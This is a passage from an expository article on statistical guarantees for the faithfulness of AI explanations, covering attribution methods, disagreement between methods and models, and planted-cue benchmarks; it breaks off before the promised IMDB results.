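# Can the faithfulness of AI explanations be given statistical guarantees, as prediction accuracy can?

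## What an accuracy guarantee is, and what it would take for an explanation

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning concerned with why a model produced a particular output. Its methods produce explanations a person can read, such as a score for each part of the input, a highlighted passage, or a few sentences of reasoning. Faithfulness, or fidelity, is how accurately such an explanation reflects what produced the output. It matters wherever people treat an explanation as evidence about the model. For example, American lenders must tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision. Under the official interpretation of the rule, those reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (quoted in Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). A bank that uses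 a machine-learning model to make the decision and an explanation method to produce the reasons in the rejection letter needs to know how often those reasons accurately describe what led to the model's decision.

A standard statistical guarantee for a model's prediction accuracy is the exact confidence interval for a proportion, which the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Whether explanations can have a comparable guarantee depends on which parts of this method also apply to them.

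### How accuracy gets its guarantee

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as loans that will default and loans that will not. Its true error rate is the probability that it gets a new case wrong. Nobody can observe this probability directly, but a tester can collect fresh cases with the correct answer for each (the label), run the classifier on them and count the mistakes. The rule for scoring each prediction is called the loss, and the simplest version assigns 1 to a wrong category and 0 to a right one.

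If the cases are independent draws from one source, each test case works like a toss of the same biased coin, which lands on "error" with probability $p$. The number of errors in $m$ cases then follows the binomial distribution, and the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j} p^{j} (1-p)^{m-j}.$$

Langford (2005) derives the whole guarantee from this formula in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*. The guarantee holds for every data distribution and every classifier, as long as the developers chose the classifier without seeing the test cases.

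Suppose the classifier makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. The observed rate is 5%, and the true rate could be somewhat lower or higher. The exact method goes through the candidate values of $p$ and throws out those that fit the count badly. A true rate of 3% goes, because it would very rarely produce as many as 50 errors. A true rate of 7% goes too, because it would very rarely produce so few. For a 95% interval, the cut-off is a probability of 2.5% on each side. The surviving values run from about 3.7% to 6.5%. No search is necessary in practice, since the two ends are quantiles of the beta distribution, for which *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives the general formulas. With these numbers they are

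$$p_L = \text{Beta}^{-1}(0.025;\ 50,\ 951), \qquad p_U = \text{Beta}^{-1}(0.975;\ 51,\ 950).$$

The 95% describes the procedure. If many testers each drew their own 1,000 cases, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. The share can exceed 95% because the exact interval tends to be a little wider than necessary, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out. Langford also gives a cruder formula, the observed rate plus or minus $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2m}$, where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure and $m$ is the number of cases. Here it gives a much wider interval, 0.7% to 9.3%, but it makes the effect of sample size easy to see, since quadrupling the number of cases halves the width.

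The calculation requires no knowledge of how the classifier works, so it applies equally to a two-line rule and a network with billions of parameters. According to Langford, the one assumption that nobody can verify is independence. In his example of rain forecasts, two consecutive days are hardly independent, while well-separated days come close. Labels can also be wrong. If they are, the interval covers disagreement with the recorded labels, but people can check a sample of them.

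The guarantee has two limits, which also apply to everything built on it. First, it covers only the distribution that supplied the test cases, so a bank that tested its model on last year's applicants has no interval for its accuracy on applicants in a recession. Second, even if the distribution stays the same, the tester has to decide which population the result describes. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The wider claim needs a wider interval because the choice of questions adds uncertainty.

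The other limit is that an error rate is an average. If a classifier errs on half of the cases in a group that makes up a tenth of the population, and never errs elsewhere, its overall error rate is 5%. That figure is badly misleading for a member of the group. Conformal prediction attaches a range of answers to each new case, but the guarantee in its basic form also holds only on average over cases.

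### Three kinds of explanation

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) compares forms of explanation on a single fact-checking example. A language model has to decide whether a piece of evidence supports the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. The evidence places the riots in Los Angeles County.

An attribution gives every input feature a score for its contribution to the prediction. In text, the features are usually words or word fragments. In Sun's example, the highest scores might go to "Rodney", "California" and "USA". In a loan application, the features would include income and debts.

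A rationale is a highlighted passage or a short text offered as the reason for the prediction. Here it could be the phrase "the most populous county in the USA" together with "Los Angeles County", or a sentence such as "The evidence puts the riots in Los Angeles County, which has more residents than any other US county." A system may write that sentence after it has chosen its answer.

A chain-of-thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. For this claim, the text might state where the riots happened and which county is the most populous, then compare the two and conclude that the evidence supports the claim. Because the text comes first, it can influence the answer, but the order alone does not establish that it did. A model could reach "supported" from a few familiar names and still write out the steps.

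### How attribution methods compute their scores

Attributions have the most developed mathematics of the three, and most of the statistical work starts from them. The simplest method uses the gradient. Write $f(x)$ for the model's output on input $x$, say the probability of default, and $x_i$ for feature $i$. The gradient attribution is

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ moves slightly. It is cheap, and it can miss a feature completely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a one-feature network whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the feature is the only thing that could have raised the output to 1.

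Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a reference input $x'$, the baseline, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

With a baseline of 0, the feature in the example now gets a score of 1, because the line passes through the stretch where the output rises. The scores always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

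LIME needs no gradients and works on any model it can query. It makes many altered copies of the input with some features switched off, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple model to the results, typically a linear one with few terms. The fit gives more weight to copies closer to the original. The simple model's coefficients are the attributions.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are now the $d$ features, which form the set $N$. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

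$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly those features precede $i$ in a random ordering. So one can also compute the value by switching features on one at a time, recording the change in output when feature $i$ is switched on, and averaging over all orderings. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once $v$ is fixed, this is the only additive attribution with three properties: the scores account for the full output, absent features score zero, and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that feature's score does not fall.

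### Masking and the choice of baseline

The phrase "when only the features in $S$ are present" leaves open what replaces the other features. Most models cannot run on a partial input. A loan model, for example, expects a value in the income field. Removing a feature therefore means substituting something else for it, which is called masking. The substitute can be a fixed baseline such as zero, an average, or random draws from other people's data. LIME, applied to images, replaces a patch with the average of neighbouring pixels. For integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image, on which an object recogniser should give a neutral output.

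These choices change the answer. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take a model that multiplies two features, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, and explain its output of 1 at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature one half. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives the second feature all the credit, because only that feature differs from its baseline value. Both calculations are correct. Similarly, when the baseline is a black image, a black pixel scores zero even if the model depends heavily on it, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero.

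When missing features are filled in by random draws, the draws can either ignore the remaining features or come only from cases that match them. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using matching cases but, to simplify the computation, allow the assumption that features are independent, which real features seldom are. If two columns in a dataset always hold the same number, masking one and keeping the other creates an input that never occurs, and the model's output on it may have little to do with its normal behaviour. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the same worry about tests that alter the most important pixels and measure how much the score drops, since the score may drop only because the network never saw such images in training.

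*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) deals with this by including the masking rule in the definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful relative to a stated family of input changes and a stated tolerance. Its scores must predict the effects of those changes to within the tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for the altered inputs. This definition is testable, but it is narrower than the everyday idea of a true reason, since the same attribution could be faithful for one family of changes and not for another.

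Sundararajan and colleagues could find no empirical test that separated an attribution method's errors from the model's, so they argued instead from axioms, properties that any good attribution should have, such as completeness. Unlike a confidence interval, a proof that a method satisfies an axiom holds on every input and needs no sample, but it shows only that the attributions have that property. In the multiplication example, both sets of scores sum to exactly 1, as completeness requires, yet they divide the credit differently. Proofs that only one method satisfies a set of axioms also depend heavily on their exact assumptions. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) later gave versions with different sets of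 axioms.

### Why people cannot supply the labels

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) explain in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that asking experts which explanations are right measures plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. Experts cannot judge faithfulness, because if they already understood how the model reached its answer, they would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with passages that human annotators marked as relevant has the same defect. Those passages record what a person would have used, and a model may have used something quite different, especially when its answer is wrong.

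Measuring whether explanations help people does not solve the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. To illustrate the harm, they describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

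Independent cases are as easy to collect for explanations as for predictions, but an accuracy guarantee also needs a correct label for each case, and nobody has labels for the true reasons behind an ordinary large model's everyday answers. Engineers can record every number that the network computes on the way to an answer, but they have no agreed way to turn billions of numbers into a statement like "the model relied on the applicant's debts", against which they could mark an explanation right or wrong. Small decision trees are a partial exception, because the path to the answer is the reason. Another is an experiment in which researchers plant a cue in the training data so that they know the model relies on it.

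Researchers therefore measure a proxy, a property they can check that should go along with faithfulness. Suppose a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and a method highlights a few words in each as the rationale. A tester takes 1,000 reviews, keeps the highlighted words, replaces the rest with random words from other reviews, and finds that the prediction changes in 50 of them. By the same calculation as in the loan example, the true rate of changed predictions lies between 3.7% and 6.5%, with 95% confidence. This is a valid statistical guarantee about how often predictions change under one masking rule. Concluding that at least 93.5% of the explanations are faithful would also require assuming that an explanation is faithful whenever the prediction stays the same, which the statistics don't establish.

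### Sampling error, computation error and validity error

A faithfulness estimate can be wrong for three separate reasons, and published error bars rarely cover all of them. One is sampling error, which comes from testing only a finite number of cases. The interval above measures this error. With 10,000 reviews and the same 5% rate of changes, the interval would be less than one percentage point wide.

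Computation error comes from approximating a quantity that has an exact definition. Computing a Shapley value for 20 features involves about a million subsets, and each further feature doubles the number. Software therefore estimates the value by averaging over randomly chosen orderings of the features. The estimate is right on average, and using four times as many orderings halves its typical error. Integrated gradients has the same problem on a smaller scale, since a computer replaces the integral with a sum. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5% of the integral. Computation error affects even a single explanation of one input, and more computing time reduces it. When a program reports a Shapley value of 0.31 plus or minus 0.02, the 0.02 describes how far the estimate may be from the exact Shapley value under the chosen masking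 rule. It doesn't show whether that Shapley value describes the model's reasons.

That remaining gap, between the proxy and faithfulness itself, is validity error. Suppose a spam filter flags any message containing "prize" or "lottery", and an explanation for a message containing both highlights only "prize". If a tester keeps only that word, the filter still flags the message, so the explanation passes a test of sufficiency, which checks whether the highlighted part is enough to reproduce the prediction. If the tester instead deletes only "prize", the filter still flags the message because of "lottery", so the explanation fails a test of whether the prediction depended on the highlighted part. Testing a million such messages would put the two pass rates at 100% and 0% with almost no sampling error, but it would not show which rate measures the explanation's faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues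 trace such conflicts to the explanations themselves, because a highlighted word can mean "this was enough" or "this was needed", and the highlighting doesn't show which.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect that some gap of this kind will always remain, because an explanation is shorter than the computation it describes and has to leave something out. They conclude that researchers should measure how faithful a method is for a given task or region of inputs, rather than classify it as faithful or unfaithful. Researchers could put a confidence interval around such a measure, but they would still have to choose what it should measure.

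We can then ask three questions about any proposed guarantee for explanations. The first is what it bounds. In the film-review test, it bounds the rate at which predictions change when random words replace the unhighlighted ones.

The guarantee in that example holds over a particular distribution, made up of reviews like the 1,000 in the sample and replacement words from the same source. The choice of distribution matters. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, note that an explanation system for an animal recogniser might reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia, and that testers may have to measure faithfulness again in each new setting.

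The proxy may not capture all of the model's reasons. For the film reviews, a stable prediction means that the highlighted words are usually enough on their own to produce that prediction. The model may still have used other words in the full review, as the spam filter did with "lottery".

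## When attribution methods disagree about the same prediction

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. If they usually matched, their agreement would be some evidence that they were right, and running a second method could help make up for the missing faithfulness labels. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) gave this disagreement its name in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* and measured how common it is. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy contributed to a loan denial and another in which the same bankruptcy counted against the denial.

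### How to measure agreement

All but one of the interviewees thought it pointless to compare the raw scores of different methods, since LIME's and SHAP's are different kinds of quantity. They looked instead at which features came out on top, in what order and with which sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Suppose that two methods explain the same rejected loan application, with positive scores for features that favoured rejection:

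| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | debts, +0.5 | income, −0.4 |
| 2 | income, −0.3 | debts, +0.3 |
| 3 | age, +0.1 | years in job, −0.2 |

Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that appear in both lists, here two out of three. Sign agreement counts only the shared features that have the same sign, and is also two thirds. Rank agreement counts only those in the same position, and is zero. Signed rank agreement requires the same sign and position, so it is zero too. Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement need no cut-off. Rank correlation compares two complete orderings and runs from −1 for exactly reversed to 1 for identical, while pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. A figure for "agreement" is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which measure was used.

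### What the comparison found

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to LIME, integrated gradients, the plain gradient and three other methods. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling, SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and Gradient×Input multiplies each feature's gradient by its value. The researchers used the six methods to explain the predictions of eight models on four datasets: COMPAS (seven features of 4,937 criminal defendants), German Credit (twenty features of 1,000 loan applicants), a collection of news articles, and a collection of photographs.

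For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, so one method's feature ranking tended towards the reverse of the other's. Some pairs, such as the gradient and SmoothGrad, consistently agreed. Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, which has more features to rank, and stronger still on the news articles, where rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On the photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches of the image, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

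The methods disagree because they compute different quantities. Sampling error cannot account for the disagreement, since the standard errors on COMPAS were at most 0.009. Computation error can't either. Seven features have only 128 subsets, so the researchers could compute the Shapley values exactly, and for the other methods they used enough samples that adding more hardly changed the scores.

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of COMPAS explanations and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and Gradient×Input 7.0% of the time. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, 32% were that an explanation matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Matching intuition suggests that an explanation is plausible, not that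 it is faithful. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five described no way of resolving them, and two proposed a fidelity metric.

Fidelity metrics might not settle which of two explanations is more faithful. Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of three common metrics can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

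### Correct methods with different results

A small calculation shows how this much disagreement can arise without a mistake. Take the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 3), where its output is 3. The gradient is

$$\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2}\right) = (x_2, x_1) = (3, 1),$$

so a small increase in the first feature raises the output three times as fast as the same increase in the second.

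With the baseline (0, 0), the Shapley values are (1.5, 1.5). Switching on either feature alone leaves the output at 0, because the other factor is still zero. Whichever feature is switched on second therefore gets the whole 3, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1.5. With the baseline (1, 0), the Shapley values are (0, 3). The first feature already has its actual value, so switching it on changes nothing, while switching on the second feature takes the output from 0 to 3 in either order.

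The first feature thus comes out as more important, equally important, or irrelevant, and all three results are true of the model. The gradient measures the output's sensitivity to small changes, while Shapley values divide the output's change from a chosen baseline among the features. Sarpong and Commey, whose multiplication example this one adapts, call this "disagreement without error". They also cite a study of integrated gradients in which changing the baseline from zero to the average reversed the signs of most features of the same input. The two bankruptcy explanations could have differed for a similar reason.

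Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that most of the disagreement between methods is of this kind. They trained neural networks on synthetic data in which every feature had a known, separate effect on the outcome, then checked how well each method's scores correlated with those effects. For continuous features, the plain gradient's correlations were scattered around zero. Integrated gradients with an average baseline and methods that approximate Shapley values had high correlations and gave very similar results to each other. In a further test, only 10 of 20 features influenced the outcome, and the plain gradient identified them almost perfectly when the effects were linear, so it can be a good way to find which features matter even though it is a poor way to divide an output among them.

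This is good evidence that methods often differ because they measure different quantities, but it doesn't cover the hardest cases. The synthetic data had no correlated features and no interactions like the multiplication above. The known effects were those of the process that generated the data, which a network may have learned imperfectly. Correlation also ignores constant shifts, so two methods can both correlate perfectly with each feature's effect across a thousand applicants and still rank the features differently for one of them, which matters because a rejection letter is about a single applicant.

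### A protocol for investigating disagreement

Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement is evidence about the model only to the extent that the methods share their masking rule, baseline, path from baseline to input, and distribution of altered inputs. They propose that an investigator first check that both methods explain the same output number and score the same units, for example patches rather than pixels, and then compare their masking rules and baselines. The investigator then reruns each method with more computation to see how far its scores are from their exact values, and should report a substantive disagreement only if the methods still differ. Integrated gradients is unstable if it orders the features differently from one run to the next with the same baseline and number of steps. A difference between integrated gradients and SHAP doesn't support any conclusion until these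 checks are done.

Many of the comparisons by Krishna and colleagues would stop at the second check. For instance, the plain gradient has no baseline, so its differences from KernelSHAP are unsurprising.

The protocol leaves out the path from the baseline to the input, although Sarpong and Commey's own principle includes it. For example, for $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2^2$ at (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), the exact Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2) and exact integrated gradients are (1/3, 2/3). The output, features and baseline are the same, but the answers differ because Shapley values switch features on one at a time, while integrated gradients moves both together along a straight line. The comparison would therefore pass every check, and the protocol would classify it as a substantive disagreement, although both answers are right.

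*GRANITE* (2026) also traces disagreement to masking and the handling of interactions, and its method looks for regions of the input space where explanations agree. The choice of attribution method matters less inside such a region. But if the methods differ elsewhere, somebody still has to decide which quantity counts as the model's reason, and that can't be settled by checking the methods' settings.

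### Can agreement serve as an error rate?

Suppose that someone has decided. Two methods now have the same target, say the feature with the largest exact Shapley value under a fixed masking rule, and each method names one feature per case. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the rates at which they name the wrong one. If both are right about a case, they agree, so whenever they disagree at least one is wrong. The disagreement rate $d$ therefore satisfies

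$$d \le e_1 + e_2, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \max(e_1, e_2) \ge \frac{d}{2}.$$

If the methods disagree in 40% of cases, at least one of them errs at least 20% of the time, and calculating this takes no labels. A tester who finds 400 disagreements in 1,000 independent cases gets a 95% interval of about 37% to 43% for the disagreement rate $d$, by the same calculation as for a classifier's errors. The tester can then state with 95% confidence that one method has an error rate of at least 18%. This is a statistical guarantee about explanations, but it sets a minimum error rate rather than a maximum, and it does not identify the worse method.

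It also holds only if both methods estimate the same quantity. In the multiplication example, the gradient and the Shapley values disagree, yet each has an error rate of zero for its own quantity. So halving the figures from Krishna and colleagues doesn't give error rates.

In the other direction there is no guarantee at all. Consider a yes-or-no question, such as whether income is among the three most important features, and let $e_{12}$ be the rate at which both methods get it wrong. Then

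$$d = e_1 + e_2 - 2e_{12}.$$

Two methods agree fully ($d = 0$) if neither ever errs, but also if both err together in 30% of cases, or in all of them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows how much this overlap matters. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent errors would coincide in 0.5% of cases, but the true figure could be as high as 5%. Standard upper bounds on the overlap require labels.

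If three attribution methods made their errors independently, their three pairwise agreement rates would give three equations for the three unknown error rates. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) discusses a proposal of this kind for classifiers and argues that its published solution is wrong. For attribution methods, independence is already doubtful, because many of them use the same gradients or the same kind of altered inputs. LIME and KernelSHAP, for example, both query the model on artificial inputs that may look unlike real data. Sarpong and Commey recount how other researchers exploited this by building models that discriminate on real cases but not on the artificial ones. Both methods then produced explanations that showed no sign of the discrimination, so a user who took their agreement as confirmation would have become more confident in a wrong explanation.

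### Training models so that explanations agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, propose removing disagreement by changing the model. During training, they penalise the network both for wrong predictions and for differences between two explanations of each prediction, the gradient and integrated gradients. A weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets how much the second penalty counts.

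On a California housing dataset, with $\lambda = 0.5$, pairwise rank agreement between these two methods rose from 87% to 96% on new cases. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was used in training, rose from 56% to 79%. The training reduced accuracy, by less than two percentage points on a dataset of electricity prices, but the networks remained more accurate than linear models on all three datasets tested.

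By the inequality above, a lower disagreement rate lowers the minimum error that a tester can prove. It does not limit the actual error, since training could have changed the network's gradients in a way that misleads both methods alike. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested for this by adding random junk features to the data. These features don't help prediction, so the network should rely on them little and a good explanation should seldom rank them highly. On the electricity data, LIME put a junk feature in its top five in 11.8% of cases after ordinary training and in 9.1% after consensus training. For SmoothGrad on a bank marketing dataset, the rate fell from 43.1% to below 1%.

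These results make it unlikely that the explanations fail completely. However, the test detects only one type of error, which is ranking useless features as important. An explanation could pass and still be wrong about which of the useful features the network relied on.

The gains also have a more favourable reading. Consensus training made the networks behave more like linear models. In a linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere along the path from the baseline, so sensitivity at the input equals average sensitivity along the path. The methods may therefore agree because the different quantities they measure have converged. Linearity doesn't fully explain the gains, since another training technique (weight decay) made networks similarly linear with almost no gain in agreement. In any case, the new explanations describe a new network. A bank could use consensus training to build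 a model that is easier to explain, but it would learn nothing about the model that rejected last year's applicants. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that more consensus does not inherently make a model more interpretable. They suggest using consensus as a sanity check, but agreement is weaker evidence when a network has been trained to produce it.

### Equally accurate models with different explanations

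One can also keep the attribution method fixed and vary the model. Many models may perform equally well on a dataset while reaching their predictions in different ways. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

For *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023), Müller, Toborek and colleagues trained 100 neural networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on news articles. Networks trained on the same dataset had the same design and saw the same data in the same order, differing only in their random starting values. The researchers kept the networks within 5% of the best one's accuracy, whose outputs were nearly indistinguishable, and compared explanations only where two networks predicted the same category. The same attribution method still gave widely differing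 explanations for different networks. There was also no consistent ranking of which pairs of methods disagreed most, so a bank can't look up in advance which two methods will conflict on its model.

Computation error also varied between networks. Some needed up to twelve times as many samples or steps as others before their explanations stabilized, and the default settings in a popular software package were too low for many of them. Müller and colleagues conclude that developers must tune these settings separately for each model and must never reuse one model's explanation for another, even when the two models perform similarly.

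*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) extended the comparison to different types of model, using four tree-based models and one linear model (logistic regression) on 24 datasets. When all five predicted the same category, 35.4% of 93,510 pairwise comparisons of SHAP scores had a rank correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the linear one. For COMPAS defendants whom both types rated high-risk, the main factor was prior convictions in the tree-based model's explanation and age in the linear model's.

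Some of the gap between trees and linear models may come from the explanation software. The study used one version of SHAP for trees and another for logistic regression, and these versions can differ in their masking rules. Sarpong and Commey's protocol is meant to catch such differences. When Thackshanaramana repeated the comparison with LIME on five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. The paper attributes this to LIME's use of linear approximations, but the difference between SHAP versions could also contribute.

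Explanations of two models can differ without either being wrong. If one lending model relies on income and another on debts, faithful explanations of the same rejection will name different features. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cautions, however, that low agreement between attributions is not conclusive evidence that two models work differently, since the attributions may be wrong.

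This limits the use of the reliability score that Thackshanaramana proposes. The score is the average rank correlation between the explanations of several models that predict the same category. When four models' explanations of a case scored above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation agreed with them 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% for scores below 0.5. Thackshanaramana describes the score as a heuristic with "no formal statistical guarantees". A tester could add a guarantee by putting a confidence interval around the 89.2%, but the interval would only bound the rate of agreement with another model. A bank has to explain the model it used, and if that model relies on something the others don't use, a faithful explanation of it will get a low score.

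## Tests on models with planted features

An accuracy test needs a correct answer for each case, which comparing explanations across methods or models doesn't provide. Researchers can create correct answers by planting a feature. They add a cue to the training data and arrange the data so that a network can become accurate only by using the cue. An explanation that ignores the cue is then wrong, even if many other explanations agree with it.

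### How the test creates a correct answer

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine a network that learns to detect cancer from X-rays. Some of the X-rays come from a cancer centre that stamps the time in the corner, so the stamp correlates with cancer and the network may learn to use it. But the network may instead rely on medical signs alone, and then an explanation that ignores the stamp is correct. A cue's correlation with the label therefore doesn't establish which explanation is correct. An earlier test with pictures of dogs and birds had this problem. Its designers counted the background as the only correct explanation, but Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those pictures could also classify them accurately from the animal alone.

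To rule this out, they first weaken the link between the original features and the labels by keeping each image's label with probability $r$ and flipping it otherwise. A network that uses only the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most $p^* = \max(r, 1-r)$. This limit is 80% at $r = 0.8$. At $r = 0.5$ the labels are random, so nothing in the original image helps to predict them.

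The next step is to alter part of the image depending on its new label, for example by adding a watermark to every positive image. The labels are then predictable again, but only from the watermark.

The testers then train a network and check its accuracy on fresh images prepared in the same way. A network that ignored the watermark could still score well by luck, but the probability of at least $k$ correct answers in $N$ cases is no more than

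$$\sum_{n=k}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (p^*)^{n} (1-p^*)^{N-n}.$$

A classifier that ignores the watermark can be right at most 50% of the time, so its chance of getting at least 190 of 200 cases right is below $10^{-43}$. The binomial calculation that bounds a classifier's error rate can therefore also show that the classifier relies on the watermark. This provides a known answer to check explanations against, which is normally missing.

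The last step measures how much of the attribution falls in the altered region $R$. If $s_i$ is the score of feature $i$ and there are $d$ features, the share is

$$\text{Attr}(R) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} |s_i|}.$$

For a nearly perfect network trained at $r = 0.5$, it should be close to 1, however small the region is.

The region counted as correct has to include every place where a cue could have appeared. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A network can recognise a negative image by the missing watermark at the top, and an explanation that highlights the empty top edge is then correct. A tester who counted only the bottom edge would mark it wrong. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the union of all regions that any manipulation can alter, and point out that earlier tests often did not.

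### Results on photographs and reviews

For the main experiment, they trained 100 image networks to tell apart pairs of easily confused bird species, with 1,000 training photographs and 100 test photographs per species. The labels were random, and the positive photographs had one of five alterations: blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noise or a watermark. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, and the researchers used these to test the gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME, SHAP and GradCAM, which builds its map from the responses of the network's image filters.

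None of the five methods consistently put nearly all its attribution in the right region. SHAP did best, averaging 69%, but a map that spread its attribution evenly would have averaged 40%, because the regions covered that share of the image on average. The methods often did better on photographs with a watermark than on those without one. LIME, for instance, can measure a watermark's effect by hiding it, but hiding parts of an unmarked photograph seldom produces anything like a watermark. The map for an unmarked photograph could easily mislead a person about why the network called the photograph negative.

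In another 100 training runs, the researchers varied how visible the cue was. SHAP gave more attribution to watermarks in larger type, and the other combinations of method and cue showed no consistent trend. This result counts against SHAP, because people most need explanations for cues they would not notice themselves.

A further 120 networks show why the labels have to be random. When $r$ is above one half, an accurate network can use both the cue and the bird, and no single way of dividing the credit between them is correct. The Shapley rule, applied to the accuracy that each part of the image makes possible, gives only a range for the cue's share. For a nearly perfect network, that share should be at least $1.5 - r$, which is 100% at $r = 0.5$ and 70% at $r = 0.8$. SHAP's attribution to the watermark fell as $r$ rose, as expected, but even SHAP did not follow this pattern for the other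 alterations.

Zhou and colleagues also tested attention weights, which some language networks use to combine the words of a text and which people often read as attributions. They gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have used the articles. But the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

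Models that first select a rationale and then classify from the selected words alone did much better, and nearly all of them selected the articles almost perfectly. But when only the articles in one half of each review carried the label, some models also selected useless articles from the other half, so their rationales contained words that the classifier ignored.

### Planted words and changing rankings

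Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"*, kept the original data and labels and added 20% more examples with a planted cue. Each added example was a copy of a real text with invented words inserted at random positions, labelled only according to those words. Models trained on this data are closer to ordinary ones because they still have to classify normal texts, and their accuracy on those fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average. To confirm that the models used the cue, the researchers tested them on texts that all contained it. Accuracy was at least 99.7%, compared with 50% for models trained without the cue.

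The cue took three forms. In the first and simplest, a single invented word determined the label. In the second, that word determined the label only if a second invented word was also present. In the third, two words always appeared together and their order determined the label. The last two forms imitate shortcuts such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where "3" alone means little.

The researchers scored each method by the share of planted words among its top-ranked words, looking at one word for the single-word cue and two for the others. They used two types of network, BERT and an older design called an LSTM. These are results by Bastings and colleagues on film reviews from the IMDB website:

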